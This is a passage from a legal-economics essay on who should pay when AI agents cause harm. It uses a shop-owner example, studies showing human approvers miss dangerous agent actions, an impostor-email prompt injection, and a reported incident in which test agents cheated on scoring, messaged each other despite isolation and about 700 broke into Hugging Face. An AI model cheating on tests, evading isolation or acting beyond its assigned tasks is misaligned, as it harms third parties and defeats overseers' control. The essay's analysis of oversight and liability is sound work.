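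If full review cost only £33, Marta would comply, because that is less than £35. The extra reviewing would then cost £18 and prevent only £15 of harm. But if the court accepted a complete lack of oversight as reasonable, she would do nothing and outsiders would bear £50 a week. In this example, requiring too little oversight is a much more expensive mistake than requiring too much. Shavell also finds that courts should generally require somewhat more care than would otherwise be best, because the added expense discourages people from activities that are barely worth doing.

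Outsiders can prevent accidents too. If the law always compensated the cyclist in full, in the model she would stop using lights, though real cyclists also want to avoid injury. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, which in its simplest form denies her compensation if she took too little care.

That gives both sides a reason to be careful, but Shavell proved that no liability rule can also get both activity levels right. Marta will run the right number of agents only if she bears the whole loss. The cyclist would also have to bear the whole loss to ride past the shop the right number of times, and under a liability rule they can't both bear it. In his later survey, Shavell mentions that both would have the right incentives if Marta paid the state and the cyclist bore her own loss, but the cyclist would then get no compensation for her broken wrist. Since there is little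 reason to discourage cycling past a shop, it is better to concentrate on Marta's activity level.

Marta's customers are in a different position because they choose to deal with her. If they knew how dangerous each shop's agent was, they would avoid the dangerous shops or insist on lower prices, so shops would take care even without liability. But customers who know only the average risk can't reward a careful shop. Somebody buying a lamp online can't see how closely the shop's owner watches the agent.

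### Do people catch an agent's mistakes?

The example assumes that spot checks prevent six mishaps in ten. Much of the recent evidence casts doubt on whether human oversight works nearly that well.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

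If the testers' success rate applied to Marta, her £15 spot checks would prevent only £6.80 of harm a week, so people overall would be better off if she skipped them. An automated check as good as Anthropic's would prevent £44.50 of harm a week.

Anthropic sells the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real owner would. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

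Users of the agent approve 97% of its permission requests, which is not alarming in itself because most requests are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. People seem to think harder about a plan than about its fiftieth step, although many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests switched off.

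In a smaller experiment on subtler mistakes, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes made errors the supplied tests did not detect. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). At that rate, Marta's checks would prevent £19.70 of harm, just enough to justify spending £15 on them.

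Participants who fixed an error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, perhaps partly because participants had seen their first results.

Most worryingly, in 79% of the cases where participants missed the error, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at four or five out of five. In Shavell's model, owners know how much their checking reduces the risk. An owner who wrongly thinks she catches nearly every error will check too little even under strict liability, and won't learn this until people bring claims against her.

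A visible failure made people more alert, though apparently not for long. Participants caught half of the hidden errors that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, a lawsuit that Marta might face next year will do little to keep her alert on a day when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people working with the agent got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers then designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found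 errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

The cost of oversight also varies between agents that seem equally good. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Two of the systems answered 72.8% and 72.5% correctly by themselves. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed a human to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. These review rates depend on an assumed accuracy for the reviewers, which the study did not measure. But they show why an owner who is liable for mistakes should care about more than an agent's average accuracy, since an agent whose mistakes are easy to pick out costs less to oversee.

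Oversight may also become less effective over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to supervise it, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The paper recommends that developers make users pause at important decisions, and that employers rotate supervisors and train them to recognise fatigue. It is a position paper and does not test these measures on agents.

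Many organisations still depend on people to oversee their agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 working systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, and the recent ones are largely about programming. Shopkeepers might be better at spotting a strange delivery time than programmers are at spotting a hidden bug.

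Given these results, a negligence rule is riskier than it looks in the model. If courts treat human approval as reasonable care, owners will pay people to click "approve", even where an automated check would prevent far more accidents. Under strict liability, Marta can choose whichever method works best, if she can find out which one does.

### Harm that no owner could prevent

Some mishaps may happen however closely the owner watches. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that owners often don't know an agent's real goals, can't predict its decisions and can't monitor every one without spending more than the agent is worth. They compare the owner to Wal-Mart when an employee commits a murder. Holding the company liable may sometimes be useful, but the employee could most easily have prevented the crime. Kolt (2026) similarly doubts that monitoring and incentives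 will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

This argument implies that liability has no deterrent effect in the extreme case where the owner could not have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues conclude only that owners' liability is not enough. They would also penalise the agents themselves by having them run companies whose assets a court could take.

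Strict liability can affect whether an owner deploys an agent even when it can't affect how carefully she supervises it. Suppose, in the model, that the chance of a mishap is 4% a week whatever Marta does. She won't buy any oversight under either rule, and she shouldn't, because it would be useless. But if she is strictly liable, the agent costs her £20 a week in expected damages, so she will switch it off if it earns only £18 a week. Under negligence she would owe nothing and keep it running.

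It may affect other decisions too, since owners can often prevent harm in other ways when watching the agent can't prevent it. An owner who can't predict what an agent will book can still forbid night deliveries, set a spending limit or choose a different agent. Wal-Mart can't forbid murder more effectively than the law already does, but Marta can take away the tool her agent would need to do the damage.

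This reply assumes that Marta has some idea of the risk. If she thinks the chance of a mishap is 1% when it is 4%, she will run agents she should switch off. An insurer covering thousands of similar shops could estimate the risk better and charge her accordingly. The reply also assumes that she can pay and that injured people can find her. Arbel and colleagues expect owners who face liability to prefer agents that are hard to trace. In the original example, Marta would abandon her spot checks under strict liability if people could trace fewer than half of the mishaps to her.

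Another objection is that someone other than the owner might be better to hold liable. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare making developers liable with making operators liable when AI systems invent false information. In their model, making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. A liable developer would add the expected damages to the price, so Marta would still pay for them. But a flat subscription fee doesn't rise when her agent books more deliveries, so she would have a reason to cancel an agent that was barely worth having, but no reason to use it less.

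### How firms respond

It is harder to find out how firms respond to liability for their agents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as potentially one of the strongest incentives to test AI systems and build in protections before release. This prediction follows the same reasoning as Shavell's and needs evidence about what firms do.

The incidents Haykel collects mostly show firms responding to publicity. In 2021 Amazon's Alexa suggested that a child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug, and Amazon quickly changed the system after news organisations picked up the story. In 2023 people tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1, and the dealer switched it off once the exchange became famous. In 2025 a customer-service bot at the software company Cursor invented a rule against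 using one account on several devices, and many customers cancelled. Cursor's chief executive apologised, gave refunds and promised to label AI-written replies.

Only one of Haykel's examples led to a ruling against a company. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the mistake. A discount on one passenger's tickets is too little money to change how an airline supervises its chatbot, unless many more passengers sue or the story drives customers away.

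Publicity can make a famous company more careful, but it is a poor substitute for liability in a small shop. Newspapers will report that Alexa gave a child dangerous advice, but they are unlikely to report that a pallet crushed a bicycle outside Marta's lamp shop. Unless Marta has to pay for the bicycle, she may have no reason to check where the next pallet goes.

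## Who counts as the owner when several parties share control?

Making the owner bear all the consequences works most easily when one party controls the agent, but usually at least four parties share control. Marta, a shop owner, can watch her agent but can't retrain it, and the company that trained it has never heard of her shop.

| Party | What it controls | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent's dispositions, such as how readily it cuts corners or obeys strangers | The company that trained the model and the one that wrote the shopkeeping software |
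| Operator | Its goals, tools and permissions | Marta |
| User | The particular task | The Saturday student, or a customer asking for a refund |
| Host | The computers and electricity it runs on | A cloud company |

The developers, the host and Marta each own part of what the agent needs to run, so property law doesn't determine which of them should pay. The power to stop the agent doesn't determine it either, because the host could stop it in a second but knows only that an account is using electricity and paying its bills.

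A single mistake can involve several kinds of control. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent chose how to pursue that goal and, while he slept, agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao proposes that a court read the agent's log to find where it departed from the task Heyneman had authorised. But a court couldn't tell from even a perfect log who should have prevented the mistake, since Heyneman might have set a spending limit and the developer might have made the agent ask before any large payment.

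Some cases avoid the problem because the injured person deals with only one company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the dispute over the bereavement discount, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. The tribunal replied that he had no reason to trust one page more than another, and awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

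Moffatt won his negligence claim without having to find out who had built the airline's chatbot. He won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the tribunal did not need to decide what an airline would owe if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and a supplier's update had then broken it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost, should pay for it, even if that party did nothing wrong. Like Shavell's model, this rule is meant to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, but it also helps to choose among several possible payers.

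Suppose 10,000 shops use the model behind Marta's agent, and a defect makes it accept any cheap delivery slot, even at three in the morning. If each owner spends £15 a week on spot checks, the total is £7.8 million a year. If the developer can correct the model once for £500,000, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider.

Now suppose the model is sound and the service comes with a rule against deliveries while the shop is closed. Marta switches the rule off to save money. She could have prevented the accident by leaving the setting alone, so she should bear the cost. The answer might change if thousands of shopkeepers had switched off the same rule because the menu called it "slow ordering", since rewriting one menu is easier than educating all of them.

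The case is harder when an outsider plants the instruction. Somebody posing as the courier emails the shop and tells the agent to leave all future pallets outside. The impostor could have avoided the accident at no cost, but nobody can find him. Of the remaining parties, the model's developer can train every copy to distrust such messages, and Marta can require her approval for any change to where pallets go. Which of them could prevent the accident more cheaply depends on how well the training works and how often couriers really change their arrangements, and a judge is unlikely to know either.

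Calabresi's fallback for such cases was to put the cost on whoever can most easily pay or persuade the others to take precautions. For Marta's agent, that is probably the company that wrote the shopkeeping software. It already has contracts with Marta and the model's developer, so it can demand safer settings from Marta and better resistance to impostors from the developer. Marta has no realistic way to negotiate with the developer herself.

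### What product liability adds

Keeper liability falls on whoever has charge of the animal, and a dog's breeder seldom pays for a bite. But an AI agent has a manufacturer, and product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products, even if they took every care. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how people assign blame for harm done by AI systems, think the same reasoning applies to most companies that train and deploy AI.

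Under product liability, the cyclist would have to prove that the agent was defective. That is easy when a bottle explodes, but harder when an agent books 10,000 deliveries properly and then leaves one pallet on a pavement, because that agent may be as good as any on the market. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is close to asking whether the designer was negligent. Strict keeper liability doesn't require a defect, so it covers accidents caused by a sound agent. Product liability, however, can apply to a developer who never had charge of the agent.

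The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends product liability to software and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Suppose Marta's shop is in Dublin and she starts using a new agent in January. If a defect in the agent led to the cyclist's injury, the cyclist could claim from the company that wrote the shopkeeping software, and also from the model's developer if the defect was in the model. As Nguyen and colleagues note, companies liable for the same damage under the directive are jointly and severally liable, so the cyclist could collect the whole amount from either.

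The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. An outsider's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the developer owes. So if an impostor's email succeeded because of a security weakness that counts as a defect, the developer would have to pay the cyclist in full.

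But the directive covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Companies cannot claim, and nobody can claim for a damaged reputation or for a bad purchase by an agent. Free software developed outside commercial activity is also exempt.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue operators for fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. In certain circumstances, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. EU law would therefore help the cyclist in Dublin prove a defect against the developers, but would not help him or her prove that Marta was careless. Under keeper liability,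 by contrast, Marta would be the easiest person to sue.

### The excuse that California removed

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. If the accident happened in California, Marta and both developers would lose that defence.

The law removes a defence without making anyone strictly liable, so the cyclist still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for her claim. Yao points out that it also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. Marta can argue that the model was badly trained, and the developers can argue that she should have restricted its deliveries. It is unclear whether a cloud company that only supplies computing power has "used" the agent.

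California's older rules on dividing damages would then apply. If several defendants are at fault, the cyclist can generally collect her medical bills and lost wages from any of them, but each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain. If a jury put 80% of the fault on Marta and she had no money, the cyclist would lose 80% of her compensation for pain.

### Seven hundred agents and one company

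In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had developed the agents, owned them and set them running, so nobody had to work out which of several companies controlled them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

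The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information on how the test was scored. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face thought they were looking for the answers. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

The METR report has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact what they wrote, though they say that any redaction important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

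OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The report also found, as quoted by CyberScoop, that the models' tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for the public ChatGPT. An automatic review system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The way an operator sets up a model can therefore greatly affect its behavior, even if its developer has trained it badly. However, OpenAI made these measurements itself, and it was responsible for both the training and the set-up.

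OpenAI also had a warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company on June 27 to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. Staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

### California's case

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told him it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

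Bonta relies on two laws, neither specific to AI. He argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also relies on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to customers separately.

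OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued five developers, including OpenAI, over similar events. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) lists an intrusion into an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If other labs have the same problem, that is a weak defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole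 industry can be careless.

An earlier lawsuit depends partly on what OpenAI knew. In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, partly for breaking California's computer crime law, which applies only to people who act "knowingly". The nonprofit argues that employees or officers caused the intrusion with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins also sees an obstacle to proving knowledge, since OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face specifically. Under AB 316, OpenAI can't argue that the agents acted autonomously, but it can still argue that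 it didn't know what they were doing.

### What strict keeper liability would have changed

Under strict keeper liability, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the break-in cost. The case might be short because it wouldn't matter whether the attack was foreseeable, what the staff on call thought in June, or how other labs behave.

OpenAI might well be liable even under the scienter rule, which holds keepers of ordinary animals liable only once they know of a danger. After June 27, it had reason to know that its agents were evading the limits it had set. These agents also fit the category of wild animals much better than Marta's do. They ran on unreleased models and could break into computers, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed safeguards for testing.

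A legislature would first have to extend keeper liability to stolen data and the cost of investigating a break-in. Even the EU's new directive wouldn't help, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI had not put the prototype on the market. Keeper liability would fill a gap, because product liability protects people from what developers sell, and a developer's most dangerous agents may be ones it hasn't released.

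Strict liability would not give Bonta most of what he wants. It would make OpenAI pay only for the harm that happened, which may have been small compared with what 700 agents could have done to a hospital. A company that expects to pay for every accident would in theory still take the small chance of a disaster into account, but in practice it may underestimate that chance or be unable to pay. A court order to improve the testing environment would reduce the danger sooner.

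Strict liability might also reveal less about what happened. To show that OpenAI was careless or misleading, Bonta has to find out what its staff knew and how they supervised the agents, and other developers could learn from the answers. If carelessness is irrelevant, the company can pay without explaining anything. Hugging Face seems to have valued an explanation. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, initially asked OpenAI, instead of suing, to publish the records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build better defences.

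### How people divide the blame

When several parties share control, American juries often have to assign each a percentage of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested how they might do this with 199 online participants in the United States. Each person judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and some deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI system (Marta's role), the company supplying it (the study's "deployer") and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

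About 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI system in at least one case. Three of them divided the blame for the leaked manuscript in the same way at first, giving the system 15%, but then reassigned that 15% differently. The last column shows how much of a $100,000 loss the victim could recover if a court deducted the victim's own share of the blame.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system | Victim could recover |
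|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

Surprisingly, learning that the machine couldn't be at fault led Participant C to blame its supplier less.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) gave a larger share to the victim, the user or both. The researchers' benchmark would have given the system's whole share to the company, on the assumption that the company ought to absorb all of it. The 71 therefore include participant B, who increased everyone's share in proportion. A stricter measure counts only answers that gave the victim or user more than a proportional increase, and 26 of 95 (27%) did so. This suggests that most people don't try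 to protect the company, but a sizeable minority do shift blame towards the victim or user.

Unlike real jurors, these participants neither heard lawyers argue nor discussed the case with each other. Still, the results suggest that a law directing juries to divide fault as they see fit would sometimes make Marta or the cyclist pay for what the agent did, even if the developer could have prevented it more cheaply. One participant took the opposite view: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

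### Ways of dividing the bill

Lawmakers could divide liability by how much control each party had. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy for agents. The user would be mainly liable at the lowest levels, and liability would shift towards developers as autonomy increased. The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the car from liability while the car drives itself. Colorado will use a version of this approach for discrimination by automated decision systems from January 2027. Nguyen and colleagues report that courts there will divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

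Marta can make the agent safer by choosing its tools and limits before it starts, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car can do little to make the car safer. If her liability falls as the agent becomes more autonomous, she has a reason to choose the most autonomous setting and stop monitoring the agent. The developer has the opposite incentive, to add an "approve" button so that she appears to be in control. But the experiment with planted commands showed that people often approve dangerous actions. A rule based on control should therefore consider what each party could easily have done to prevent the harm, rather than how many controls it was given.

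Dividing the bill by fixed percentages has another weakness, which we can see by extending the earlier example. Without any precautions, Marta's agent causes £50 of expected harm a week. Her spot checks cost £15 and prevent £30 of it. Suppose the developer could also add a safeguard that costs £6 a week per shop and prevents another £10, whether or not she checks. Both precautions are worth taking. In the table, Marta and the developer are assumed to respond only to what they would have to pay.

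| Who pays for the harm | Marta checks? | Developer adds the safeguard? | Total weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta pays for everything | Yes, saves £30 | No, saves nothing | £35 |
| Developer pays for everything | No, saves nothing | Yes, saves £10 | £46 |
| Marta pays 60%, developer 40% | Yes, saves £18 | No, saves £4 | £35 |
| Marta pays, then recovers £10 from the developer if the safeguard is missing | Yes, saves £30 | Yes, saves £10 | £31 |

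No other percentage split would work either, because Marta checks only if she bears more than 50% of the harm, and the developer adds the safeguard only if it bears more than 60%. The last rule succeeds because each party bears all the harm it could have prevented.

Under that last rule, the operator pays first. The cyclist claims from Marta, whose shop she can easily find, and Marta can then recover money from the developer if it failed to take a worthwhile precaution. Somebody still has to decide whether the precaution was worth its cost, but the two businesses argue about that after the cyclist has been paid. British law treats self-driving cars similarly. As Interface explains, the insurer compensates the injured person and can then claim against the manufacturer or software developer.

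Marta may struggle to recover anything. The developer's terms could exclude her claim, and a lawsuit over a broken wrist might cost more than she could win. Interface notes that companies further down the supply chain often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have little power to negotiate. If she can't recover the money, the outcome in the table's last row becomes the one in its first. She could instead offer to pay extra for the safeguard, which would save her £10 and cost the developer £6. But she would have to know that it works, and an owner with one shop has few ways to test it.

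Joint and several liability lets the injured person choose whom to pursue. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who is 1% at fault for her own $100,000 loss can collect the other $99,000 from a company that is also 1% at fault. The company can then try to recover $98,000 from the person responsible for the remaining 98%, but it bears that loss if the person can't pay. They propose this rule for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. It would protect victims when juries shift the machine's share of the fault to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim.

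Jurors might invent fault in a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how the percentages of fault they assigned would affect the payment. Among those who learned of a rule with a sharp threshold, such as joint liability, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. These results are reassuring, but for one of the four rules tested they are consistent with an effect of up to 15 percentage points.

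If everyone can pay and recover what they are owed, joint liability leads to much the same result as making the operator pay first. The two rules differ when Marta has no money. Under joint liability, a developer that was even slightly careless may have to pay her share, so it has a reason to watch what its customers do. It might refuse to let an agent book deliveries at three in the morning, and it might stop selling agents to small shops.

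## What if no owner can be found, or the owner cannot pay?

Joint liability helps the cyclist only if somebody other than Marta was at fault and has money. If the developers did nothing wrong, the cyclist has to find the agent's owner, and the owner has to be able to pay. If the agent had booked the pallet from an anonymous account, she would have nobody to sue. If she found the owner but the owner had only £100, she could recover at most £100.

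### Disowning an agent to avoid tax

Tyler Cowen worries about ownerless agents mainly because of tax. In *We’re putting chatbots to work; that ought to be taxed*, Cowen (2023) argues that if these agents worked tax-free, as honeybees do, they would undercut human workers, who pay tax. People would also have a reason to disown their existing agents. Marta could deduct the cost of her agent as a business expense, renounce it or sell it to a shell company, and let it carry on working for her. Cowen adds that the problem grows as developers get better at making agents do what people want, because Marta can safely disown an agent only if it will keep serving her.

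The trick would save her less tax than it seems. Lamp customers pay Marta, so the shop's profit is taxable whoever owns the agent. She owes no tax when the agent answers her private email, even if she owns it, just as nobody pays tax on the work their dishwasher does. Renouncing the agent would save her tax only on money it earns from strangers and keeps out of her accounts. If it earned £10,000 writing listings for other shops and spent the money on her holidays, she would save £2,000 at a tax rate of 20%. The government could tax her on the holidays instead. Cowen considers a tax of this kind but doubts that the US tax authority could find and value such benefits.

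Disowning an agent could also help its owner avoid liability. Fagan describes a creator who secretly programs an agent to work for them, while the agent looks to everyone else like an independent contractor.

Some engineers want agents to have no owners. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes agents that issue their own identities, keep their earnings in their own cryptocurrency wallets and buy their own computing power. Nobody could sue such an agent, so a program would hold a customer's payment until the agent proved it had done the work. That would protect the customer but not the cyclist, who had no agreement with the agent.

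### Catching a stray agent

An agent's owner may be untraceable because they lost an agent that carries no identifying information, or because they deliberately built one that supports itself through an anonymous payment address. Fagan's answer depends on where the agent is running.

On a private server he would use accession. In his example, an employee builds an agent on a start-up's server and leaves the company, and the agent later starts a second one there. Nobody knows where the second agent came from. But outsiders can't get into the server, so it almost certainly came from inside the company, and the company should own it. This also gives the agent an owner who can switch off the machine.

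For an agent loose in the cloud, on computers that a company such as Amazon rents to many customers, Fagan generally prefers first possession, meaning that the agent should go to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes custody. That person can then sell it to whoever values it most. Amazon has no special claim, since it did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. Fagan thinks a default claim by the government would only cause delay, since it would discourage rival claimants without giving the government control of the agent.

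Some agents aren't worth capturing for profit. Breaking into one may cost more than it will ever earn, and few people would want to own an agent that sends phishing emails. Governments or charities could then pay a bounty to whoever first captured or eliminated such an agent.

A hacker who breaks into Marta's agent may not know whether it has an owner, and the rule for the cloud creates a strong incentive not to ask. Fagan notes that American law currently forbids such break-ins and would have to change. A new law should at least require the captor to announce the find and wait before keeping the agent, just as a restaurant must hold a forgotten wallet for a while before keeping it.

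Catching one copy of an agent leaves the other copies running, and a bounty on each copy would reward people for making more. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid residents for each rat's tail they turned in, and some residents began breeding rats. Paying for evidence of who released the agent would be safer, and would also give its victims somebody to sue.

### An agent worth 100 that costs 91

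If the captor may keep a lost agent, its creator loses the investment. Fagan argues that this does not discourage people from creating agents, because nobody expects to lose one by accident. In his example, an agent is worth 100 to its creator and costs 91 to build. A creator who sees no chance of losing it will build it, but one who sees a 10% chance values it at only 90 and won't. Fagan assumes that people who lose agents by accident had put the chance at zero or close to it.

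The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on that assumption. In this example, creators build the agent only if they put the chance of loss below 9%, and they may stop doing so once newspapers have reported a few escapes. (If the agent cost 60 to build, a 10% chance of loss would make no difference, so the rule deters only projects that are barely worth doing.)

A more serious problem is that someone who never thinks about losing an agent won't do anything to prevent it. Suppose a tracking system costs 3 and cuts the chance of loss from 10% to 1%. A creator who knows the risk will buy it, because it raises the agent's expected value by 9, to 99. After paying 3 for tracking and 91 for building, the creator has an expected profit of 5. A creator who thinks the risk is zero also builds the agent but doesn't buy tracking. The ignorance that protects investment in Fagan's example therefore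 also means that one agent in ten is lost.

### Old debts and an escaped sea lion

Fagan wants stray agents to have owners partly so that somebody will pay their taxes and compensate their victims. But he doesn't separate harm done before an agent is captured from harm done afterwards. Suppose a stray agent would earn its captor £5,000 but has already caused £20,000 of damage. If the captor inherits the debt, as the buyer of a Roman slave did, nobody will capture the agent and it will keep running. If the capture cancels the debt, an owner can clear an agent's debts by abandoning it and having a friend capture it. It would be better to make the captor pay only for harm done after the capture and leave the previous owner liable for the rest.

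An agent may also cause harm while nobody has charge of it. If liability ended with ownership, people would mostly abandon their most harmful agents. Each week, an agent might save its owner £20 but cause £50 worth of harm, however well she supervised it. Under strict liability, she would switch it off. If she could disown it and still benefit from its work, she would leave it running and be £20 a week better off. An owner who lost her agent through carelessness would also benefit from the rule, because she would not have to pay for any harm it did afterwards.

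Animal law prevents owners from escaping liability by abandoning their animals, because it treats ownership and liability separately. A New York court held in 1898 that the owner of an escaped sea lion no longer owned it, but in England the last keeper of a released animal stays liable for it. If the same rules applied to agents, an owner who let one go could lose the right to its earnings and would still have to pay for its accidents until another person took charge of it.

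Property rules give owners a reason to keep valuable agents traceable. Ranchers brand their cattle to prove which ones are theirs, and a first-possession rule makes such marks more important for agents, because an unmarked agent goes to whoever catches it. But owners have no reason to mark an agent that brings them only lawsuits. The keeper's continuing liability works better for harmful agents, because it gives the owner a reason not to lose them.

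Keeper liability also makes owners prefer agents that are hard to trace, so it needs a separate penalty for running an agent without identification.

### An owner with £100

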